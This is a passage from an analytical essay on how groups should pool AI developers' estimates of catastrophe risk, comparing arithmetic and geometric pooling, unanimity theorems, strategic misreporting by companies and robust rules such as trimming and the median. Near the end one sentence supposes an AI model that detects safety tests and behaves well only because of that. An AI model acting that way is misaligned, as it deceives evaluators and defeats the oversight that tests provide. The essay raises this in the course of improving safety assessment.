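Geometric pooling also gives different answers depending on what is pooled. If two experts each give a probability for every possible year of failure, pooling those distributions geometrically gives a constant annual risk of 5.2%, not the 1.04% that comes from pooling their annual risks directly. Sevilla considered a version of this mismatch a strong argument against the geometric mean. Averaging fails his test too, because a mixture of two different constant risks is not a constant risk.

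### One estimate for every use

Sevilla argues against Ord that a group should work out what it believes before it considers what to do. Ideally, the pooled figure would be the probability of a catastrophe given all the information in the developers' estimates, which would make it the group's best estimate for any purpose. If the group wants to treat the risk as higher for precautionary reasons, Sevilla argues, it should do so whichever pooling method it used. On this view, aversion to catastrophe belongs in the threshold.

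One advantage of keeping caution out of the pooled probability is that a group won't count it twice. Suppose a group wants to give a catastrophe five times the weight that its expected harm justifies. It could cut its threshold from 2% to 0.4%, or it could multiply its pooled estimate by five. If its forecasters do one and its board does the other, the group will be twenty-five times as strict as expected harm alone would justify.

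Averaging is also an unreliable way to be cautious, because it raises the probability of unlikely good outcomes as well as bad ones. In Ord's own example, it favours the gamble over the safe option. Suppose one of the two companies puts the chance that an untested safeguard will work at 0.1% and the other puts it at 10%. The arithmetic pool is about five times as high as the geometric pool, so a group that averages would be more willing to rely on the safeguard.

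Another of Ord's examples drew a complaint of this kind. One surveyor puts the chance that a rented flat will collapse tonight at 50%, another puts it at 1 in 10 trillion, and Ord says you shouldn't stay there. A commenter replied that no flat on a rental site has a 25% chance of collapsing tonight, and that it makes no sense to admit this and then act as if the 25% figure could be right.

That complaint is fair against anyone who uses the average as a safety margin, but Ord and Mennen think the average is the best estimate when nobody knows which expert to trust. If they are right, lowering the threshold can't replace averaging, because the reduction needed depends on the experts' estimates. Suppose the estimates are 0.1% and 10% and the threshold is 2%. A group that pools geometrically would have to count a catastrophe as about twice as bad to reach the same decision as a group that averages.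 If the lower estimate were one in a billion, the group would have to count a catastrophe as about 1,900 times as bad.

Sevilla's ideal also doesn't lead to the geometric pool in general. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart describe conditions under which full Bayesian updating on the experts' reports gives the same answer as geometric pooling, and they call those conditions restrictive. So a group can agree that belief and caution should be separate and still believe 5.05%.

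Neyman and Roughgarden's work on scoring rules raises a different difficulty. They imagine a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida one probability that a hurricane will hit Miami, when three equally trusted models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic pool is 35% and the geometric pool is 31%. Which figure suits the meteorologist depends on the scoring rule, and choosing that rule requires a judgment about how the forecast will be used.

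Sevilla maintains that even an approximation to the ideal figure should not depend on what it will be used for, because the best approximation is already as good as it can get. That seems right for the ideal figure but less so for a rule of thumb, which will sometimes be wrong. A group has reason to prefer a rule whose errors do less harm. In the earlier example with a 2% threshold, wrongly going ahead does about three times as much harm as wrongly stopping. Caution can therefore reasonably influence the choice between two rough methods, as long as the group doesn't also lower its threshold for the same reason.

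### Keeping the whole spread

Ord would prefer not to reduce the estimates to one number. He says an ideal method would calculate expected value from the whole distribution of estimates, perhaps including values between those the experts gave. He concedes that this is too general to offer much guidance.

Sevilla admits that he too would be more nervous about a decision when forecasters disagree widely. He argues that this is because the spread indicates how far new information might move the pooled estimate. The spread therefore matters when the group can learn more before it acts, and otherwise a single number is enough.

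An example supports him. Suppose the release is worth $20 billion, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and each company has an even chance of being right. The pooled risk is 5.05%, so the group should stop. Now suppose a test could reveal which company is right. Half the time it would favour the optimist, and the group could then release the model for an expected gain of $19 billion, so the test is worth up to $9.5 billion. If both companies had said 5.05%, the pooled risk would be the same, but there would be no disagreement for the test to settle.

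The test is also valuable under the geometric figure. A group that puts the risk at 1.04% gives the pessimist a 9.5% chance of being right. Without the test, it would release the model for an expected gain of $9.6 billion. With the test, its expected gain would be $17.2 billion, so the test is worth $7.6 billion. No real test is this decisive, but the two groups could agree to pay for a good one even though they disagree about the release.

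A wide spread does not always mean the evidence is weak. In a counterexample to Sevilla, a senior official gives a 90% chance that the government will adopt an unusual policy, and every other forecaster says 1%. These forecasts should raise your estimate much more than a unanimous 10% would. Sevilla accepted the correction and said he was unsure how to state his point formally.

The stated estimates may also leave out some uncertainty. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that any estimate of AI existential risk is subject to uncertainty about which options exist and which outcomes are possible. If every company has overlooked the same danger, the range from 0.1% to 10% may be too narrow.

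Economists formalize keeping the spread by letting a group hold a set of probabilities and rank one option above another only if it is better under every probability in the set. With a threshold of 2%, the release is worthwhile at 0.1% but not at 10%, so the group can't rank releasing against not releasing. It needs a further rule to decide, such as acting on the highest estimate alone, which is more cautious than either pool. Danan and others showed in 2016 that such groups can respect their members' unanimous preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also requires the group to respect its members' indecision. Under that paper's assumptions, the group must then ignore some members' values, even if everyone has the same set of beliefs.

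### What unanimity requires

Separating belief from caution creates a problem when members differ in both. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share and never chooses an option when every member prefers another. They proved that, under these assumptions, one member's beliefs must always determine the group's beliefs.

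Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a sharper result for two people whose probabilities differ and whose values differ by more than a change of scale. If the group maximizes expected utility and shares every strict preference that both people hold, it must copy one person's probabilities and values entirely. If it must also prefer any option that one person prefers and the other is indifferent about, no group probabilities and values can meet all the conditions.

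Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. If we average their beliefs and their values, the duel is worth −2. Two AI companies might likewise both prefer racing over a joint pause because each is confident of winning. Gilboa and colleagues argue that a group need not follow a unanimous preference that depends on contradictory beliefs.

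They therefore require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes being compared. Under this weaker condition, the group's beliefs are a weighted combination of its members' beliefs, and its values are a weighted combination of their values. The weights need not be equal, and a further condition is needed to ensure that they are positive.

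For companies with the same values, Mongin's analysis leads to averaging their probabilities even under the stronger condition. If a group respects every indifference its members share, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. If both companies put the loss from a catastrophe at L, equal weights give an expected loss of (0.1% × L + 10% × L)/2, or 5.05% of L.

Geometric pooling can violate these conditions. Suppose two companies agree that a release has a 2% risk of catastrophe but disagree about the kind.

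| | Misuse | Loss of control | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2% |
| The other company | 0.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Arithmetic pool | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Geometric pool of the three outcomes, rescaled | 0.44% | 0.44% | 0.88% |

With a threshold of 1%, both companies want to stop, but the geometric pool permits the release. If the group pools only the total, the result is 2%, which is high enough to stop the release.

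Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, would not regard the companies' agreement as binding, because people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. In his example, everyone believes that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich requires a group to respect unanimous preferences only when its members agree on every probability.

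Both sides have a point in the companies' case. Each company thinks the other is worried about the wrong danger. If they compared their evidence, they might persuade each other that both dangers are unlikely, and the total would fall below 2%, or that both are real, and it would rise towards 3.8%. Using the geometric pool means assuming something like the first outcome, and a cautious group would want to hear the reasons for that before relying on it.

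### Staying consistent over time

Because Dietrich's requirement is weaker, he can add another, that a group should revise its preferences rationally. If everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences should be those it had planned to have on learning it. He proves that a group that maximizes expected utility can meet both requirements, and change its preferences continuously as its members' do, only if it averages values and pools beliefs geometrically. The theorem keeps each member's weight fixed, so a change in a company's beliefs can't change its influence.

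Averaging can fail the consistency requirement in a way that costs money. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) describe a company whose board aims only to make money. Half the board gives an anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory a one-third chance, and the other half reverses the figures. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent. A broker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives that a probability of 5/9, so the board accepts.

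The anvil factory then fails. The broker offers another bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average probability that it will fail is one half, so the board accepts again. The board has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a matching bet.

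Geometric pooling avoids the loss by giving each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of one quarter. The first bet then has an expected payout of $18,500, so the board declines it, even though every member thinks it is a good bet. Russell and colleagues prove that no pooling rule that treats two people alike can both update consistently and keep every probability they agree on.

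The equivalent danger for developers is that the group abandons its plan when the time comes to follow it. In the earlier example of a laboratory's finding, averaging gave 34.7% if the companies pooled first but 26.8% if they updated first. With a threshold of 30%, a group that averages would plan to stop if the finding appeared, but would go ahead once it did.

A group can average without this problem if it updates its weights on the evidence. In the example, half of Acme's board gave the anvil failure a two-thirds chance and the other half gave it one third, so after the failure their weights should become two thirds and one third. The probability that the balloon factory fails is then 4/9, the second bet has an expected payout of about $16,400, and the board declines it. Neither theorem rules this out, because both assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' current beliefs,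 whereas these weights also depend on how well each half predicted past events. To use this method, developers would need to record what each company expected from every important test.

Dietrich's theorem also excludes the case of exactly two possible states, such as catastrophe or no catastrophe. Averaging satisfies his conditions there too, because the only informative fact the group can learn is which state is true. The theorem becomes relevant once the group also assigns probabilities to test results or to different kinds of catastrophe.

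Dietrich acknowledges that averaging works better when a group divides events more finely, because the averaged figures still add up. He replies that people's own estimates change when someone points out new possibilities, so even averaged beliefs are not stable in practice. The survey of AI researchers whose typical answer rose when the question mentioned losing control may be an example. But that instability comes from the developers' answers, and is no reason to add another source of instability by pooling geometrically.

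### Doubt about the rule itself

A group may remain unsure which rule is right. Suppose its threshold is 2%, and it gives a credence (a degree of belief) of c to the reading on which the risk is 5.05% and the rest to the reading on which it is 1.04%. The overall risk is then

c × 5.05% + (1 − c) × 1.04%.

This is above 2% if c is more than about 24%. Comparing how bad the two mistakes are gives the same figure. Wrongly going ahead is about three times as bad as wrongly stopping, so a 24% chance of the first balances a 76% chance of the second.

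| Threshold | Credence in the arithmetic reading above which stopping is better |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 11% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 3% | 49% |
| 4% | 74% |

This calculation averages probabilities, so a supporter of geometric pooling might object that it assumes the method in dispute. If the group instead took a weighted average of the two readings' log odds, stopping would be better only when c was above 41%. When c is between 24% and 41%, the decision depends on whether the group averages probabilities or log odds to account for its doubt about the rule, which is the same choice as in the original dispute.

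The dispute makes no difference at this threshold for an evenly divided group. Averaging the two readings gives 3.05% and pooling them geometrically gives 2.31%, both above 2%. If the group is also evenly divided between those figures, applying both rules again gives 2.68% and 2.66%. Further rounds converge on about 2.67%, so the group should stop.

Even someone who prefers the geometric pool for experts' estimates also has a good reason to average at this stage. The two readings are mutually exclusive accounts of how the estimates arose, and the credences are the group's own. Sevilla accepts averaging when probabilities come from mutually exclusive assumptions. Averaging here therefore doesn't assume that averaging was right for the developers' original estimates.

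This defence works only if each reading is a factual claim, such as "exactly one company's theory is correct". Someone might instead pool geometrically because it makes the group consistent over time, or because the members agreed to it as a fair procedure. That person has not expressed a 76% belief in any fact, and could reasonably refuse to give a credence.

Answers other than 5.05% and 1.04% are also possible. If the companies had independent evidence and a common prior of 0.01%, the correct figure would be 53%. A group that otherwise accepted 1.04% would have to stop if it gave this interpretation a credence of just 2%. Averaging over interpretations therefore gives great influence to the most alarming one, much as averaging over developers gives great influence to the most worried one. Before a group lets an interpretation decide the matter, it should ask what evidence supports it. Here,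 it should ask whether the companies really did start from 1 in 10,000 and run independent tests.

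## What happens when an estimate is zero, careless or strategic?

If one developer in a group puts the risk of a release at exactly zero, the geometric pool is zero, even if everyone else is nearly certain of a catastrophe. The arithmetic pool falls by no more than that developer's share of it. If five developers honestly report estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, the arithmetic pool is 2.88% and the geometric pool is 1.00%. If the developer at 1% reports zero instead, the arithmetic pool drops only to 2.68%. Likewise, a single estimate of 100% makes the geometric pool 100%. If one developer reports zero and another reports 100%, the geometric pool is undefined.

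*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". The paper treats a neural network as a group of agents and counts the effect as an advantage, because every agent can rule out an outcome it detests. That makes sense if the pooled probabilities determine what the group does. But a developer's estimate of zero does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and only stops the group from taking it into account.

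Forecasters do sometimes answer zero, and six of the seven zeros that Grilo left out of his figures for extinction from AI came from superforecasters. In the geometric pool, leaving them out gives no influence to someone who wrote zero but a great deal to someone who wrote 1 in 100 billion for the whole period to 2100, or about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Replacing the zeros with that lowest nonzero forecast would have lowered the pool from 0.0055% a year to 0.0023%, and replacing them with one in a million a year would have lowered it to 0.0046%. The arithmetic mean can include the zeros as they are, which lowers it only from 0.120% to 0.115%.

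### How far one report can move each pool

The table shows what happens if the developer that believes 1% reports something else and the other four are honest.

| Report | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 2.68% | 0.04% |
| 0.001% | 2.68% | 0.25% |
| 1% (honest) | 2.88% | 1.00% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| 99.9999% | 22.7% | 28.6% |

An estimate that is too low distorts the geometric pool more than the arithmetic pool, while one that is too high distorts the arithmetic pool more, at least until someone claims to be almost certain of catastrophe.

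In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen favours averaging probabilities partly because one unreliable source can't move the average of many probabilities very far, but can move the average log odds without limit. This is less reassuring when the group and the risk are small. One developer in five can raise the average by up to 20 percentage points, about seven times the honest pooled estimate.

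Averaging does not always protect against understatement either, because the highest estimate can make up much of the average. If the developer whose estimate is 10% reports 0.001% instead, the arithmetic pool falls from 2.88% to 0.88% and the geometric pool from 1.00% to 0.16%.

### Which way would a developer misreport?

A developer that wants to release its own model has a reason to understate the risk, since it would collect most of the profit and bear only part of the harm. Suppose the group pools geometrically and blocks a release if the pooled estimate is above 0.5%. Honest estimates pool to 1.00%, which would block the release, but the developer whose honest estimate is 1% can get it approved by reporting 0.03%. If the group averages instead, the pooled estimate can't fall below 2.68%, whatever that developer reports.

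A developer has a commercial incentive to overstate the risk of a rival's release. Suppose the group averages its estimates and blocks any release above 5%. The honest estimates average 2.88%, which would allow the release, but the developer at 1% can stop it by reporting 12%. Under geometric pooling, it would have to report about 98%. Each rule is vulnerable to a plausible lie, because a false 12% would hardly stand out in a group that includes an honest 10%, and a false 0.03% would hardly stand out next to an honest 0.1%.

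The incentive to overstate is probably the weaker of the two. A developer preparing a similar model would have to explain why its own was safer, and its rivals could retaliate when its turn came. Developers might even approve one another's releases by giving low estimates.

The Space Shuttle is the best-known case of a low estimate from people who wanted to go ahead. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that management's figure would allow a launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss. The arithmetic pool of the two figures is 0.5% and the geometric pool is 0.03%. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%, so the arithmetic pool was too low by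 a factor of about three and the geometric pool by a factor of almost fifty. However, people remember this disagreement because of the disaster, so it is weak evidence about how often the optimists are wrong.

### Strategic reports in theory

Developers could also misreport with good intentions. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study a group that averages its members' probabilities to make a shared investment. Everyone wants the group to do well, but each member trusts her own probability and reports whatever will bring the average closest to it. In a group of two, a member who believes p and expects the other to report r does best to report 2p − r, or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is above 1.

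Suppose one company believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, another believes it is 10%, and each reports whatever figure brings the arithmetic average closest to its own belief. The optimistic company reports zero. The pessimistic company then reports 20%, which makes the average 10%, and the optimistic company can't lower it because it can't report less than zero.

With n members reporting strategically, the average is the median of their n honest estimates and n − 1 "phantom" estimates, spaced evenly at 1/n, 2/n and so on. For the five developers, the phantoms are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the median of all nine numbers is 10%, the highest honest estimate. The developer with that estimate reports 50% and the other four report zero, which makes the average 10%. When the risks are small, strategic averaging thus lets the most worried developer determine the result, whereas under the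 unilateralist's curse the most optimistic one decides.

The model assumes that members know one another's beliefs and that the group can adjust its investment by degrees. The result is much the same for a go or no-go decision, because one high enough report can stop a release when a small group averages its members' reports.

Under the geometric pool, the same game has no stable outcome unless the reports are limited. If the pessimist reports 10%, the optimist has to report about 1 in 111,000 to bring the pool down to 0.1%. The pessimist can then restore the pool to 10% by reporting 99.93%, and the optimist can bring it back to 0.1% by reporting 1 in 1.4 billion. If nobody may report below 0.01% or above 99.99%, the optimist can go no lower than 0.01%, and the pessimist can keep the pool at 10% by reporting 99.2%.

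Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, ask whether any rule prevents members from moving the pool towards their own beliefs by misreporting. The median does this for a single yes-or-no event and an odd number of members. A developer whose estimate is above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher figure, because the median doesn't move, and reporting a lower one can only move the median further from what the developer believes.

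For several linked events, they prove that no rule can prevent such manipulation unless it ignores a unanimous group or always follows one member. The median fails there because the medians for different events may be inconsistent. Suppose three developers estimate the risks of misuse and of loss of control, which they treat as separate kinds of catastrophe. One says 2% and 0.1%, another 0.1% and 2%, and the third 0.1% for both. The median is 0.1% for each kind, which adds up to 0.2%, but the median of their totals is 2.1% because two of the three put the total risk at 2.1%.

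A group can avoid this problem if the outcomes have a natural order, such as the number of deaths. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, pool the probabilities that the harm exceeds each level. The medians of these probabilities are always consistent, because everyone's probability of more than a million deaths is no higher than their probability of more than a thousand. Another of their rules adds evenly spaced phantoms, as in the investment game. Both rules resist manipulation, but for the five developers the rule with phantoms gives 10% and the plain median gives 1%, so resistance to manipulation does not determine which figure a group should use.

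Laraki and Varloot designed their rules for cases where nobody can reward accurate experts afterwards, because the event is far off or a mistake would be catastrophic. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time and has faced several controversies over committee members' conflicts of interest.

The median's guarantee holds only for developers that want the pool to match what they believe. A developer that believes the probability is 10% but wants its own release approved can report zero and lower the median from 1% to 0.3%.

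Dietrich and List add that an opportunity to manipulate need not lead to manipulation. A manipulator has to know the others' estimates, work out what to report and be willing to report it. A false report can also damage the manipulator's reputation, especially after a discussion in which everyone has explained their views. But such a discussion also reveals the others' estimates, which makes manipulation easier. Developers could keep some of the secrecy and some of the reputational risk by submitting sealed estimates first and defending them afterwards.

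### When the argument behind a low estimate is wrong

An honest developer can also report a figure that is far too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

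P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer puts the risk of a release at 0.001% because its monitoring would catch any dangerous behaviour in time. It admits a 5% chance that this argument has a serious flaw, in which case it would put the risk at 2%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.001% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.101%, which is about a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the monitoring seemed perfect, the estimate couldn't go below 0.1% until the developer had better reasons to trust the argument.

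If this developer replaces the one at 1% in the group of five, correcting its estimate from 0.001% to 0.101% raises the geometric pool from 0.25% to 0.63%, but the arithmetic pool only from 2.68% to 2.70%. A group that pools geometrically therefore has to look for this kind of mistake, which a group using the arithmetic mean can largely ignore.

A 5% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of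 the energy.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven used about 30 steps to put the risk of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flaw in an argument does not necessarily mean that the risk is higher than estimated.

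*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a more extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If the developer who estimated 1% reported 10⁻⁴⁰ instead, the geometric pool would fall to about 1 in 4 billion, even though another member of the group estimates 10%.

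Even skilled forecasters are inconsistent about small probabilities. In October 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month (Samotsvety, 2022). Its direct estimate was 0.066%, but multiplying its estimates for the three steps leading to such a strike gave 0.019%. The steps covered a longer period, so their product should have been the higher figure. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the results, considered a threefold difference fairly normal for events below 1%. The group had also published slightly different figures a day earlier, then corrected them after finding a mistake in its pooling.

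### When a very low estimate deserves its influence

A developer might object that a calibrated forecaster's extreme figure is informative. If events she gives a one-in-a-million chance do happen that often, a group that treats her estimate as 0.1% discards most of what she knows. Neyman considers it an advantage of geometric pooling that it gives weight to experts' low probabilities. Ord and colleagues also accept that people can estimate very small probabilities, because running a lottery requires it.

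It is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster is calibrated at that level. If she made 10,000 independent forecasts of one in a million, and the events were really ten times more likely than that, there would still be a 90% chance that none of them happened. People trust the odds of a lottery because they understand how it works, not because they have watched millions of draws. A low estimate for an AI release deserves similar trust only if it rests on a similar understanding, for example that the model is a slightly modified version of a weak one already in wide use.

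Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the estimated risk. They reply that when the argument gives an extremely small figure, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, a developer that is almost certain of catastrophe should lower its estimate.

More evidence can lower the floor. If the developer with the monitoring argument finds a second, independent argument that also has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If the risk is 2% when both fail, the floor falls from 0.1% to 0.005%. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis used this approach, giving three arguments against a black-hole disaster so that each covered cases where the others might fail. For AI models, the arguments have to fail for different reasons. Two kinds of test are not independent if a model could detect that both are tests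 and behave well only for that reason.

### Limits, trimming and the median

A group can try to limit the effect of bad estimates by setting a minimum allowed estimate, by dropping the highest and lowest before pooling, or by taking the median. The table applies each method to the five developers' estimates. The last column assumes that everyone answers honestly but the most worried developer estimates a 90% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%.

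| Rule | All as before | 1% developer reports 0.001% | 1% developer reports 50% | Highest honest estimate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 2.88% | 2.68% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| Geometric pool | 1.00% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Geometric pool, minimum of 0.1% | 1.00% | 0.63% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Geometric pool without highest and lowest | 0.97% | 0.45% | 2.1% | 0.97% |
| Median | 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |

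A minimum removes the problem of zeros and limits careless understatement without lowering any high estimate. But it can also override well-founded low estimates. If all five developers have good reasons to put the risk at one in a million, a minimum of 0.1% raises the pool to 0.1%, and a group with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would stop a harmless release. The choice of minimum also affects the result. With a minimum of 0.01%, the understated pool in the table would be 0.40% instead of 0.63%.

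Some forecasters already use informal minimums. A Samotsvety member mentions a rule of thumb from another forecasting site never to go below 5% when an event depends on one person's decision, because outsiders can't see that person's reasons. For developers, a fixed minimum seems cruder than asking each one how likely its safety argument is to be wrong and how high the risk would be if it were. Developers that have already allowed for such errors then wouldn't have to do so again.

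Dropping the extremes can change a forecast considerably. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) pooled eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. The geometric pool was 3.1 in a million with all eight estimates and 24 in a million without the highest and lowest. Trimming raised the figure almost eightfold because the lowest estimate was much further from the rest, in ratio, than the highest.

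The October forecast shows how the other rules compare. Its seven estimates for London ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1%.

| Rule | Chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.20% |
| Median | 0.10% |
| Geometric pool without highest and lowest | 0.066% |
| Geometric pool | 0.020% |

A dropped estimate still affects the result, as Samotsvety points out, because it determines which others remain. When the developer whose real estimate is 1% reports 0.001%, the group drops the 0.001% and keeps another developer's honest 0.1%, which it would otherwise have dropped, so the trimmed pool in the first table still falls by more than half.

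Chen and colleagues note that research on robust pooling has only recently begun to consider experts who behave strategically. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) assume that up to k experts may report anything. They prove that trimming, which means dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest, minimizes worst-case regret. Regret is how much more a rule loses on average than an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how the experts' evidence is related. For the five developers and k = 1, trimming gives 1.43%. But the proof is limited to cases where experts report only "high" or "low", the loss is the absolute error, and the share of adversaries is small enough. Guo and Kong found that with less restricted reports and evidence, even a small group of adversaries can do serious damage.

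The main weakness of trimming is that it discards a lone honest warning just as it would a dishonest estimate. If the most worried developer finds a serious fault and raises its estimate from 10% to 90%, the trimmed pool does not change, even though this is the estimate the group most needs to understand.

The median has the same weakness but a clearer guarantee. As long as three of the five developers are honest, it stays between the lowest and highest honest estimates. That range can still be wide. In the table, the median falls further than the trimmed pool when the developer at 1% understates the risk. The neighbouring estimates are 0.3% and 3%, so a false report from that developer can move the median to either one. In a larger group, the middle estimates are usually closer together, so a single false report would typically move the median much less.
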